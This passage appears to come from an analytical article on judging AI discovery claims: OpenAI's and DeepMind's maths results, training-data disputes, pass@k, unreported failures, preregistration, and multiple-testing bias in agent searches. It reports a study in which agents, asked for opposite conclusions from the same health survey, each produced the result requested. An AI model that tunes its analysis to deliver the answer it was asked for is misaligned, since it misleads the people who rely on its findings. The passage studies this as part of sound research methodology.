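Part of the dispute is about authorship. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck says he was discussing who might write a new version of OpenAI's own proof, and never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's work. Bubeck apologised for a remark about the risk to Buckmaster's career, a remark Buckmaster describes as a threat. TNW could not verify either account of these private conversations.

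The hardest question to answer is whether the pair's drafts helped to train OpenAI's model. OpenAI says this is unlikely, but that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products improved its models. De-identification removes names and other personal details but can leave a proof intact. The dates also allow for the possibility, since the pair had a Lean-verified Euler proof by 22 August and OpenAI started training its new model on 28 August. None of this is evidence that the drafts were used in training.

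TNW lists three facts that would help to settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could have trained on their data, and what the agents' logs contain. If the pair's accounts excluded their data from training, the model could not have learned from their drafts that way. If not, OpenAI could search the training data for the drafts. Finding them would show that the model was trained on the work, but not that it depended on it. To test whether it did, OpenAI would have to train a second model without the drafts.

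The agents' logs and the records of who opened customers' data would show whether any person or agent looked at the drafts directly. Dated internal messages and the first prompts would show what OpenAI had heard about the pair's method. An independent auditor could examine all of these records in confidence.

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at the Dresden University of Technology, has raised the same concern. He had discussed related problems with ChatGPT for months before OpenAI announced in August that Astra had constructed the first non-sofic group, which mathematicians had long looked for. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked. An OpenAI researcher replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom argues that the reply addressed only direct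 access, and he has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial. He was surprised that Astra had taken his approach, since most researchers favoured another. But he had co-authored a 2019 paper containing one of the ideas that Astra used, so the model could have learned it from the published literature.

The pair have since produced their own proof for Navier–Stokes. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) cites a version dated 20 November. Three days later, Coiculescu described a further result with Alpöge and Buckmaster, a singularity in the Euler equations from smooth starting conditions. *2D inviscid Boussinesq equations and 3D axisymmetric Euler equations* (2026) summarises that result. Both results came after OpenAI had published its proofs, so they can't show how far the pair would have got without OpenAI's work.

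### Answers that were already in the literature

A system can also take an answer from a published paper while the people announcing the answer believe it is new. The best-known case is OpenAI's October 2025 announcement about ten Erdős problems, for which GPT-5 had only found solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, said that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution.

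The mistake was to treat the absence of a known solution as evidence that none existed. One person maintained the list, and GPT-5 had just found papers he had missed. A proper check would have started with the model's own output, since an answer that cites an old paper is a literature search result. Scientific American reports that one of Axiom's proofs also turned out to be a misrepresented literature search result.

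A new theorem can also rest on a main argument that was already published. When OpenAI announced Astra's ten results in August 2026, it wrote that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes two results for which that statement was misleading. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in very high-dimensional spaces. Its proof depended on an argument that OpenAI's paper presented as its own but that came from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator. The other showed that a non-sofic group exists, and the key step in its proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

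Miller called this research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to attribute the ideas correctly in their paper, and he blamed the company's publicity instead. OpenAI corrected the announcement and said it would make small updates to the paper. The bound and the group are still new, but a reader who believed the first announcement would have overestimated how much of the reasoning came from Astra.

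A novelty check therefore has to cover the main steps of a proof as well as the theorem. Searching for the finished result may work better than searching for the original question, because the solution often shows which other field might have studied it under a different name. Lean can't check novelty, since it accepts a correct proof whether or not it has been published before. Whoever announces the result should say who searched, where and when, and which specialists they asked. In First Proof's third round, the referees scored attribution separately, so a correct proof that failed to credit its sources could lose marks.

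### Testing whether fresh agents can recover a result

Another way to find out what a run contributed is to give new agents the same starting point. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) turn this into the Discovery Certification Protocol in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*. The protocol applies to results that a program can score, such as faster software or a better recipe.

The researchers first record everything the original system started with, including any human guidance. After the run, they score its result on data the system has not seen, to confirm that it is a useful improvement. They then start fresh agents with the same model, tools, budget and initial information. The new agents also receive every web page the original system read, but not its run history or measurements. If any of them reaches nearly the same score by any valid method, the result counts as recovered, and the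 claim that it depended on the original research fails.

In one test, agents had to choose four indexes for an SQLite database, which work like the index of a book, to speed up 16 kinds of query. The original system measured how much work each kind of query caused and cut the total by 88.55%. None of the 96 fresh agents, which had no such measurements, came close to that reduction. In another test, agents had to find the best of 32,768 recipes for a simulated catalyst. In the other two, which used real data on yacht hulls and radar signals, agents had to estimate how four choices in a statistical analysis affected its accuracy.

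Ning and colleagues also ran paired comparisons. They started two agents from the same saved point and gave real measurements to one and an uninformative reply to the other. The table gives the results of both experiments.

| Test | Original score | Score needed to count as recovery | Best of 96 fresh agents | Recovered with real measurements | Recovered with uninformative replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
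| SQLite | 0.886 | 0.881 | 0.673 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Catalyst | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.815 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Yacht | 0.768 | 0.718 | 0.464 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Radar | 0.655 | 0.605 | 0.417 | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The paired results are strong evidence that the measurements made the difference for SQLite and the catalyst. They are weaker evidence for the other two, which did not meet the standard Ning and colleagues had set in advance for this part of the protocol. Only 30% of new agents reproduced the yacht result, even with real measurements.

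Zero recoveries in 96 attempts is consistent with a recovery rate of up to 4.68%, at 99% confidence. This limit is the rate *p* at which the chance that all 96 attempts fail, (1 − *p*)⁹⁶, equals 0.01. At that rate, 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one recovery. If the true rate were 1%, all 96 attempts would still fail 38% of the time.

The limit also applies only to the models and budget tested. All the agents used DeepSeek models, and a stronger model might recover the results easily.

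Failures are informative only if the agents could have registered a success. Ning and colleagues checked this with 45 control runs per test, all of which succeeded. In the SQLite controls, agents were given the best plan and had to submit it correctly. In the yacht and radar controls, they only had to copy text into a file, so these controls show that the submission system worked but not that the agents could do the analysis.

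The yacht and radar tasks also made recovery difficult by design. The scoring software inserted the original system's eight measurements into its answer, while the fresh agents had to guess those values. On the yacht task, the inserted measurements alone raised the score from 0 to 0.299. The system's predictions for the six remaining values raised it to 0.768, so the system contributed more than the data it collected.

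The protocol does not establish that a result is new, which Ning and colleagues leave to a separate assessment. It would catch some cases like the Erdős announcement, because fresh agents given the old paper could copy the answer from it. But if a system worked out an answer without seeing the paper that already contained it, the fresh agents might all fail even though the result was decades old. A recovery also could not settle a dispute over user data. Fresh agents with the same model would have the same training, so they might succeed because of the drafts or because the model was good at mathematics.

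The procedure could help measure human steering, because the withheld history includes any guidance people gave during the run. If fresh agents found the same proof from the first prompt alone, the later guidance was not essential. If they all failed, either the guidance or the system's own intermediate findings might have been necessary, and the researchers would have to restore each separately to find out which.

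Ning and colleagues ran the audits themselves, without the independent authority that their protocol requires for a formal certificate. The SQLite audit cost about $61, including the paired comparisons. Repeating the Navier–Stokes run 96 times would cost about $624 million at GPT-6 Astra's price for output tokens. OpenAI priced ten results at less than $2,000 each, so 96 attempts at one of them, each with the same budget, would cost less than $192,000.

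## Problems tried and failed

Ning and colleagues could put an upper limit on the recovery rate because they reported all 96 attempts, all of which failed. A company that announces ten proofs usually reports only the successes. The same ten proofs would mean a success rate of 100% if the company tried ten problems, but 0.1% if it tried 10,000.

### Failed problems and failed runs

A system may fail on a problem in every run or solve it in only some. The table shows results for an imaginary system that was run four times on each of five problems.

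| Problem | Successful runs | Chance that two of the runs include a success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| B | 1 of 4 | 50% |
| C | 1 of 4 | 50% |
| D | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| E | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Average | 30% | 40% |

The system's developers could truthfully say that it solved 60% of the problems or that 30% of its runs succeeded. The higher figure counts a problem as solved if any run solved it, so it leaves out the three failed runs on each of B and C. If the developers also left out D and E, they could report that the system solved every problem on their list.

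Researchers often use a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. If a problem had *n* runs and *c* of them succeeded, the standard estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Problem B had four runs and one success. There are six ways to choose two of the four runs, and three of them leave out the successful one, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. The score for a set of problems is the average over all of them. For the imaginary system, pass@1 is 30%, pass@2 is 40% and pass@4 is 60%.

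The simpler formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ is correct if *p* is the true chance of success, but its answer is too low on average when *p* is estimated from a few runs. With B's observed success rate of 25%, it gives 44%. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of success on each run and gets two runs. At least one will succeed 75% of the time. The simpler formula gives 0% if both runs fail, 75% if one succeeds and 100% if both do, which averages 62.5%. The pass@*k* estimate is 0% if both fail and 100% otherwise, so it averages the correct 75%.

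The estimate needs at least *k* runs per problem. Ten runs can't reveal how often a system would succeed with 100.

The research group Epoch AI has published several kinds of scores for the 48 problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in early 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of them (31%) in a single run, and that all models combined had solved 17 (35%). *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 a pass@10 score of 38%, by which time the combined total had reached 20 (42%). Epoch AI labels each figure. Without the labels, a reader might mistake the 42%, which combines every run of every model, for the newest model's success rate.

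### Ten results from an unknown number of problems

OpenAI gave no such labels when it released Astra's ten results on 1 August 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that all ten came with Lean certificates, so there is little doubt about the theorems themselves.

OpenAI published what it called "a selection of ten results" but did not disclose how many problems it had tried. It said that it tests its models on open research problems during development. The people who ran those tests presumably know how many problems the tests included and how many solutions OpenAI left out of the selection.

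The cost is also unclear. OpenAI wrote that the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems would cost roughly $2,000" at the prices of its cheaper model, Sol. Willison took this as the most OpenAI had spent on each problem. A Forbes article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000* gave it as the cost of all ten problems. OpenAI used the word "total" in the same sentence, which supports the Forbes interpretation. But Scientific American reported that OpenAI later changed at least one other sentence of the announcement, so Willison may have read different wording.

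If $2,000 is the total for all ten results, each cost $200 on average, and 96 new attempts at one of them would cost about $19,000, rather than the $192,000 implied by $2,000 per result. On either reading, the figure may leave out failed runs even on the ten solved problems, since a failed run was arguably not "needed" to find the solution.

On 2 September, Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour about the missing number. Unnamed "inside sources" had said that OpenAI tried "something like 500 problems to get their 10 solutions". This is hearsay, so the implied success rate of 2% is not reliable enough to quote as a fact about Astra.

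The cost of each success includes the failed attempts. At a hypothetical 2% success rate, a company pays for an average of 50 attempts per success. That comes to $100,000 if each attempt costs $2,000, or $10,000 if each costs $200.

Failed attempts may cost more or less than successful ones. If a success costs *S*, a failure costs *F* and the success rate is *r*, the average cost per solved problem is *S* + *F*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a success rate of 2%, there are 49 failures for each success. If successes cost $2,000 and failures cost $4,000, each solved problem costs $198,000 on average. If a company stops each failing attempt after spending $500, the average falls to $26,500. Companies tend to publish the cost of a successful run, but at such a low success rate, that is only a small part of the total.

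### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

OpenAI disclosed much more about its release of 6 October 2026. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 sets, that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors. Each set can include a main finding, supporting arguments and alternative proofs, so counting every manuscript as a discovery would have counted many findings more than once.

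The table shows the breakdown that Leech and colleagues published four days later, with each group as a share of the problem pool. The last row overlaps with the two rows above it.

| | Share of the 372 | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 100% | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solutions | 63% | 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases | 27% | 100 | 2.5% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42% | 156 | 3.9% |

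Scientific American, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), describes the 372 as results that "either resolve or make substantial progress on open problems". The 9.3% rate therefore depends on what OpenAI counts as substantial progress. The 5.9% rate is easier to interpret because it is usually clearer whether a proof settles the whole question.

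Known errors have changed these rates very little. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Removing the three withdrawn proofs lowers the 9.3% rate to 9.2%, and also removing the repaired ones lowers it to 8.9%. But those errors were found within four days, and more than half of the results had no Lean proof. No one had yet confirmed that the theorems stated in Lean were the ones mathematicians had asked about.

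The rates are also correct only if each result corresponds to one problem in the pool. One of the ten results in OpenAI's August list settles two numbered Erdős problems, so it could count as one success or two. If the October pool lists such problems separately, dividing 372 by 4,000 slightly understates the share that the model solved.

OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of the October results from a single prompt. This disclosure is valuable because it makes repeated human steering unlikely, but a single prompt can start any number of runs. If OpenAI ran each problem once, 9.3% is roughly a pass@1 score. If it ran each problem up to ten times and counted any success, 9.3% is closer to a pass@10 score, and someone who runs the model once should expect a lower success rate.

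OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces" because they compress what the model did. For the other 362 results, readers can't check whether the prompt contained a hint about the method.

#### The cost of the other 3,628

The 372 results took an average of three Pro-hours each, or about 1,100 hours in total. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give an average for the roughly 3,628 attempts that led to no published result. The table shows how much that missing average could matter.

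| Average time on a failed attempt | Total Pro-hours | Pro-hours per result | Pro-hours per full solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4,700 | 13 | 20 |
| 3 hours | 12,000 | 32 | 51 |
| 10 hours | 37,400 | 101 | 160 |

Failures could easily cost more than successes, as they do for programming agents, because a system can stop once it has a proof but otherwise continues until it reaches a limit. If failures took the same three hours as successes, each result cost nearly 11 times the advertised average. At Leech and colleagues' rough estimate of $100 to $1,000 for three Pro-hours, that would be about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Even $11,000 is low for a research paper, so OpenAI would have little to lose by publishing the actual cost.

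#### How the pool was chosen

A success rate also depends on who picked the problems. Obscure questions that nobody has tried for decades will produce a higher rate than famous conjectures, and a company can raise its rate by dropping subjects where its model is weak. Leech and colleagues call the 4,000 "major open problems", but that description doesn't show where the list came from or whether OpenAI removed anything from it.

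The apparent solutions include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models rank as the most important in mathematics. If the pool included all 500, OpenAI's model produced results on 18% of them and on about 8% of the other problems in the pool. If the pool included only some of the 500, the first rate is higher.

It would be strange if the most important problems were also the easiest. Perhaps OpenAI spent more runs on them or included only those that looked approachable. The models that made the ranking may also have ranked the kinds of problem that suit AI higher. A list of the 4,000 problems, with the number of runs at each, would show whether either of the first two explanations is right.

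Leech and colleagues call the October rate "insanely impressive" but lower than a 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. They take the 45% from a post on X by the mathematician Elliot Glazer, which its ID number dates to late September, and don't say in their summary which problems or runs it covered. If the figure described the August release, ten successes would imply a pool of about 22 problems, whereas the rumoured pool was 500. The fall from 45% to 9.3% is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's models got worse, since the later pool may have been harder or less carefully selected.

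### Google DeepMind's 700 Erdős problems

Google DeepMind published a much fuller account of its failures in early 2026. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes the answers the company's researchers got, and what became of them, when they ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia for one week in December 2025 on all 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's Erdős website then listed as open.

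Aletheia has a component that checks its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, which marked 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant area, quickly narrowed these to 27 for a smaller group of experts. The team eventually graded 200 of the 212 as right or wrong and found the other 12 ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

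| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that people graded right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new, at least in part | 4 | 0.6% |
| Apparently new and complete | 2 | 0.3% |

Aletheia's check of its own answers was unreliable, since 137 of the 200 graded answers that passed it were fundamentally flawed. The check may also have rejected some good answers, which people never examined, so the table could understate how many problems Aletheia solved.

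The number fell from 63 to 13 because in the other 50 cases Aletheia had correctly answered a different question from the one intended, and the answer was often trivial. Sometimes the website had copied a problem wrongly, or Erdős had left out a condition. More often a technical term had several accepted meanings, and the researchers hadn't told Aletheia which one the website used. For problem 75, Aletheia found a correct, nontrivial solution, but outside experts pointed out that Erdős's own formulation was flawed.

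Of the remaining 13 problems, Aletheia found published solutions to five. It worked out answers to four more, but people later found those answers in the literature. Two of the other four solutions were new, and two were partly new, with Aletheia answering one of several questions. The researchers' experts thought none of these four would merit a research paper on its own, and one of them followed immediately from published results.

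Feng and colleagues once counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they searched the literature, consulted outside experts and then published the paper. The current version lists four new solutions and nine known ones, while *From Solvers to Research* still gives an earlier count of five and eight. The number fell only because people found the solutions in earlier papers, not because of mistakes in the proofs. The researchers therefore regard their count as an upper bound on what is new, and the same caution should apply to a company that announces hundreds of new results on a single day.

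From the same data, a publicist could have announced that Aletheia was right 31.5% of the time (63 of 200 graded answers), that it correctly answered 9% of open Erdős problems, or that it made new progress on 0.6%. The 9% isn't comparable to OpenAI's 9.3%, because the models are about ten months apart and the pools of problems differ. OpenAI's results may also hold up better under scrutiny. Feng and colleagues think the problems Aletheia solved were open because they were obscure. Experts have spent years on many of the problems in OpenAI's release, so they would be more likely to know of an existing solution.

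Even in this study, it is unclear how many runs solved problem 1051, the most interesting of the four. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first answer. Four accepted it, but the fifth thought one step was too vague, and they never agreed. The paper therefore prints a proof from a second run, made later for an experiment on problems where Aletheia had already succeeded. If the fifth grader is right, only the second run solved the problem. Readers can judge for themselves because the researchers published both outputs.

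A high accuracy rate can also hide failures if the system declines to answer some problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of a set of doctoral-level exercises. More than 82% of those answers were correct, so it solved about half of the full set. Many researchers would prefer an agent that admits failure, because they have to check whatever it submits, but a company that quotes only the 82% leaves out the hard problems that the system didn't answer.

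The team stressed its failures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. Feng and colleagues argue that people who claim AI is accelerating science tend to present cases where it was faster than a person and leave out the hours experts spend checking wrong answers, finding subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions. In this study, people graded 200 answers to find four that were new. Searching for earlier solutions and establishing what Erdős had meant took longer than checking the proofs.

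### Fixing the pool in advance

The pool of problems in the Erdős study was clear because the researchers tried everything on a list that somebody else had made. Other groups can get the same benefit by using a fixed set of problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 significant problems that were still open in August. Bloom chose them, and each has a statement in Lean that a system must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. A company that reports a score can't quietly drop the problems its model failed. Writing the statements beforehand should also prevent some of the misunderstandings that accounted for 50 of Aletheia's answers.

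Epoch AI runs each model four times on every problem in a separate collection of open problems, with a limit of one million output tokens per run (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026). Four runs are enough to estimate pass@1 through pass@4. But the token limit is at the bottom of the range of 1 to 20 million that Leech and colleagues estimated for the average October result, so a model could fail Epoch AI's test on problems that its developer could solve by letting it use more tokens.

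A fixed list of problems also becomes less useful over time, because once somebody publishes a solution, later models can read it or learn it in training, and the problem no longer tests discovery. A score on 68 Erdős problems is weak evidence of how well a model would do in chemistry, or even in other branches of mathematics.

A company could use its own list of problems if it preregistered them. Medical researchers already register many clinical trials before they start, stating what they will measure and how. A company could likewise record its problems, the number of runs, the budget for each and the definition of success before its model begins. It may not want rivals to know its targets, since a rumour was enough to start OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. In that case, it could first publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that doesn't reveal the contents. When the company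 releases the list, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the list hasn't changed.

Registering the list of problems in advance suits a test better than open-ended research. It would have made little sense to forbid OpenAI's researchers from moving agents to Navier–Stokes once it looked promising. But if they had registered the original list, their final report would have had to include the problems they abandoned, and readers could have told apart a problem the agents failed to solve in 88 hours and one they left after 50.

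Preregistration doesn't stop a company from running a problem 40 times when it promised four. To catch this, the harness has to log each run when it starts, before anyone knows the outcome. An entry needs only the problem, the model version, the token limit, the tokens used and the outcome. None of this exposes prompts or reasoning, so protecting trade secrets is a poor excuse for withholding it. With such a log for the 4,000 October problems, readers could work out how many tokens the failed runs used, the number of runs per problem and a pass@*k* curve.

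A company could still delete entries from its own log. To catch this, an outside organisation could receive each entry as the run starts, or an auditor could compare the total number of tokens in the log with the company's records of chip use. Large unexplained differences would suggest missing runs.

### When one success is enough

Some people would reply that failed attempts don't matter much once AI has solved a famous problem. Epoch AI describes the results up to July 2026, such as the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. The failures that preceded a theorem also don't affect the mathematicians who use it, and human prize-winners aren't asked how many problems they gave up on.

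A single success is an existence proof that refutes the claim that AI can't do such work at all, whether it took one attempt or a million. It is a much worse guide to how the same system would do on the next problem. If a system tries one famous problem and solves it, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar problems runs from 2.5% to 100%. If it solves one of 20, the interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. Someone deciding whether to spend $1 million on the next attempt would want to know which of these records the system has. Epoch AI itself lists questions that the existence proof leaves open, beginning with how significant each result is.

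How much a low success rate matters also depends on how long it takes to find out that an answer is wrong. When Lean rejects a proof, the company loses only the computing time, so a success rate of 2% may be acceptable. At the same rate, a laboratory that can test only one candidate a month would spend about four years on each success.

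## The size of the search space and selection of the best result

An AI system may choose its suggestions from millions of candidates, and a laboratory that can test only one a month has to choose a few of those suggestions. Announcements tend to give the number of candidates the system started with and the final result. Readers also need to know how many candidates the system suggested and how many the laboratory tested.

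### From possible candidates to reported ones

Any search involves four sets of candidates: those the system could have considered (the search space), those it generated, those somebody tested and those the announcement reports. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) gives the size of each set for a search for trading rules. In the system it describes, a language model can propose a rule, but only fixed code decides whether the rule works. The paper lists the outcomes of about two dozen searches, most of which failed.

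In one of them, Zhang tested a fixed grid of 232 simple rules on the daily prices of eight exchange-traded funds. A rule passed the first stage if it met a set of conditions on historical data, such as making a profit after trading costs.

| Ratio | In this search | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Generated ÷ possible | 232 of 232 | The search missed nothing within its grid |
| Tested ÷ generated | 232 of 232 | Nobody discarded rules before the test |
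| Passed ÷ tested | 4 of 232 (1.7%) | Passing was rare, so the four could be real or lucky |
| Reported ÷ tested | 232 of 232 | Readers can allow for the number of tests |

The four rules that passed were worthless, though they would have looked like a discovery in a paper that reported only them. Some bought a fund after its price had fallen for 20 days, and others bought after it had risen for 20 days. Both kinds made money because the funds went up during the period, not because of the 20-day condition. Zhang tested three of the rules on a later period, and all three failed.

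A search rarely covers the whole space of possible candidates. In Zhang's current design, a rule combines an entry time, a condition on earlier prices and one of two kinds of trade. A trading day has about 78 five-minute entry times and thousands of pairs of moments between which prices can be compared, so a budget of 50 rules covers a tiny part of the space. If the search fails after covering so little, it provides almost no evidence about the rest. If it succeeds, either good rules are common or the system is good at finding them, and readers can't tell which from the share of the space covered.

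The second ratio matters because people or software discard some candidates before the test. Zhang's code counts proposals and tests separately. It also rejects rules that nearly duplicate an earlier one, because otherwise a system could propose one idea in 50 slightly different forms and appear to have explored 50 ideas.

### How false positives accumulate

Suppose none of the things a researcher tests has any real effect, and each test has a probability α of giving a positive result by chance. The chance of at least one false positive in *m* independent tests then follows the same formula as the chance of at least one success in several runs:

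1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

With the usual α of 5%, this is 64% for 20 tests and over 99% for 100.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of tests. One of Zhang's searches tested 84 ways that Friday options trading might predict weekend cryptocurrency prices. Without a correction, 84 independent tests of worthless ideas would produce at least one false positive 98.7% of the time. The correction requires a *p*-value below about 0.0006 (0.05 ÷ 84) for each idea, which none of the 84 achieved. It keeps the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5% even when the tests are related, although it can then be stricter than necessary.

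If few of the tested hypotheses are true, even a modest number of false positives can outnumber the real findings. Suppose an AI system tests 1,000 hypotheses, 50 of which are true, and each test detects a true one 80% of the time. The system finds 40 of the true hypotheses and, at a 5% significance level, also accepts about 48 of the 950 false ones, so more than half of its discoveries are wrong. Proposing more hypotheses doesn't improve this ratio unless a larger share of them are true.

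### Choices during the analysis count as tests

Even when an announcer truthfully reports one analysis, its result may depend on many choices they made. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, show how much freedom these choices give an analyst. They gave two agents the same American health survey from 2017–2018. They asked one for evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other for evidence of no correlation. Both agents had to use methods an epidemiologist could defend, but they could choose whom to include, how to weight them, which other factors to adjust for and how to define the outcome.

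Each agent produced the result it was asked for. The first found that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a 27-point depression questionnaire (*p* = 0.0006). The second found practically no relationship (*p* = 0.855).

These results conflict less than they appear to from their *p*-values. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045. The second analysis was less precise and couldn't rule out the effect the first one found. So the experiment shows that an agent can produce a significant or insignificant result on request, but it doesn't show that the data support two incompatible conclusions.

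Four choices with three options each allow 81 different analyses (3⁴). If an agent tries them all and reports the best, it has run 81 tests. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 98%. The real chance is lower because the analyses share most of their data, but it can still be far above 5%.

The same problem can arise when the agent runs only one test. Suppose a drug does nothing, and an agent looks at the average results for men and women, then tests only the group that shows the larger effect. If the groups are the same size, the chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, almost double the advertised 5%. The rate rises because the agent would have tested the other group if the data had come out differently. Readers could not learn this from a log of every analysis, so they also need to know whether the agent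 fixed its method before it saw the data.

Small changes to the standard for success have the same effect. One of the options trades that Zhang studied met seven of eight conditions and narrowly missed the last. Relaxing that condition would have let the trade pass, and the change would have been easy to defend as a technical adjustment. Zhang had registered the conditions beforehand and did not change them.

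How an agent divides its data is another such choice. EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show* (2026) reports on AI agents that ranked futures contracts. When the agents' developers checked them on randomly chosen days, the scores exceeded those on a private test by more than 0.2 in 26 of 28 runs, a large gap for a rank correlation, which can't go above 1. Checking on days later than those used to build the agents gave narrower gaps. Random days probably inflate the scores because they fall between days the agent has already learned from, and neighbouring days in a market are similar.

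### Why the best score is too high

A measured score depends partly on luck. The candidate with the highest of many scores tends to be lucky as well as good, so its score will usually be lower on a second measurement. The effect is strongest when the candidates differ little in quality and the measurements are noisy.

Trading strategies are a convenient example because investors rate them with a single number, the annual Sharpe ratio. This is how much a strategy's average yearly return exceeds that of a safe investment, divided by how much that excess varies from year to year. A ratio of 1 is good, and a reliable 3 is excellent.

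Suppose a researcher tests a worthless strategy, one with a true Sharpe ratio of zero, on one year of data. The Sharpe ratio divides the year's total return by the standard deviation of yearly returns, so the measured ratio varies by chance around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A worthless strategy will therefore score above 3 only about once in 740 tries.

If the researcher tests 1,000 worthless, unrelated strategies, the chance that all of them score below 3 is 0.99865¹⁰⁰⁰, or 26%. The best one therefore exceeds 3 in about three out of four searches, and its average score is 3.24.

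The table gives the expected best score for searches of different sizes. The last column shows the score that a search of worthless strategies would exceed only 5% of the time.

| Worthless strategies tested on one year of data | Expected best Sharpe ratio | Exceeded in only 5% of searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.57 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.28 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.88 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.41 |

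The last row would apply to a team of 10,000 agents that each submitted one strategy. If the team announced a Sharpe ratio of 4, a reader who thought it had tried only one strategy would almost rule out luck, because a single worthless strategy has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of reaching 4. But the best of 10,000 worthless strategies reaches 4 in 27% of searches. If each agent had privately tried 100 strategies before submitting one, the total would be a million and the expected best would be about 4.9. The correction therefore requires the number of strategies tested, not just the number of agents.

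Longer tests reduce the noise, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of years, so four years of data would halve every figure in the table. The best of 1,000 worthless strategies would still score 1.62, and bringing that down to 1 would take more than ten years of data.

Real searches usually include some strategies that are better than others. Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of 1,000 strategies are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. On one year of data, the highest measured ratio would be about 3.6 on average, but the true ratio of that strategy would average only 0.7. Such a search tends to find a good strategy but overstate its performance about fivefold.

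### Correcting for the number of trials

The correction compares the winning score with the best score that the same number of worthless candidates would have achieved by chance. Analysts in finance often use a version called the deflated Sharpe ratio, which also adjusts for the length of the test and for strategies that make small, steady gains and occasional large losses.

The correction depends on the number of distinct trials. Ten thousand agents that share a model and a prompt may propose many versions of the same strategy. If their 10,000 proposals amount to only 100 different ones, luck alone would produce a best score of about 2.5 instead of 3.85. Readers can't tell which figure applies unless whoever announces the result publishes the returns of all the strategies, or at least how strongly those returns were correlated.

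One of Zhang's searches shows how selection can affect a score. In the thirteenth run, a language model proposed selling certain one-day options on Mondays and Tuesdays. The options were on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 share index, and the trade makes money if the fund doesn't fall much that day.

| Period | Length | Trades | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 18 months | 221 | 2.94 |
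| Validation | 6 months | 43 | 3.34 |
| Final holdout | 6 months | 72 | 0.26 |

The holdout is a set of data that the system can open only once for each candidate. The code writes a permanent record before reading the data, so nobody can secretly test the same candidate on it again.

Zhang's list of searches doesn't include the number of rules tried in those 13 runs. If each run tried 50, the best of 650 worthless rules would score about 2.5 on average over 18 months and would reach 2.94 in about 8% of searches, so the discovery score alone would be weak evidence. The validation score is harder to attribute to luck, because a worthless rule chosen beforehand would do that well only about 1% of the time. But if earlier runs had also tested their best rules on the validation data, that period had become part of the search. Those six months may also have been good for a trade that loses money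 only when the market falls.

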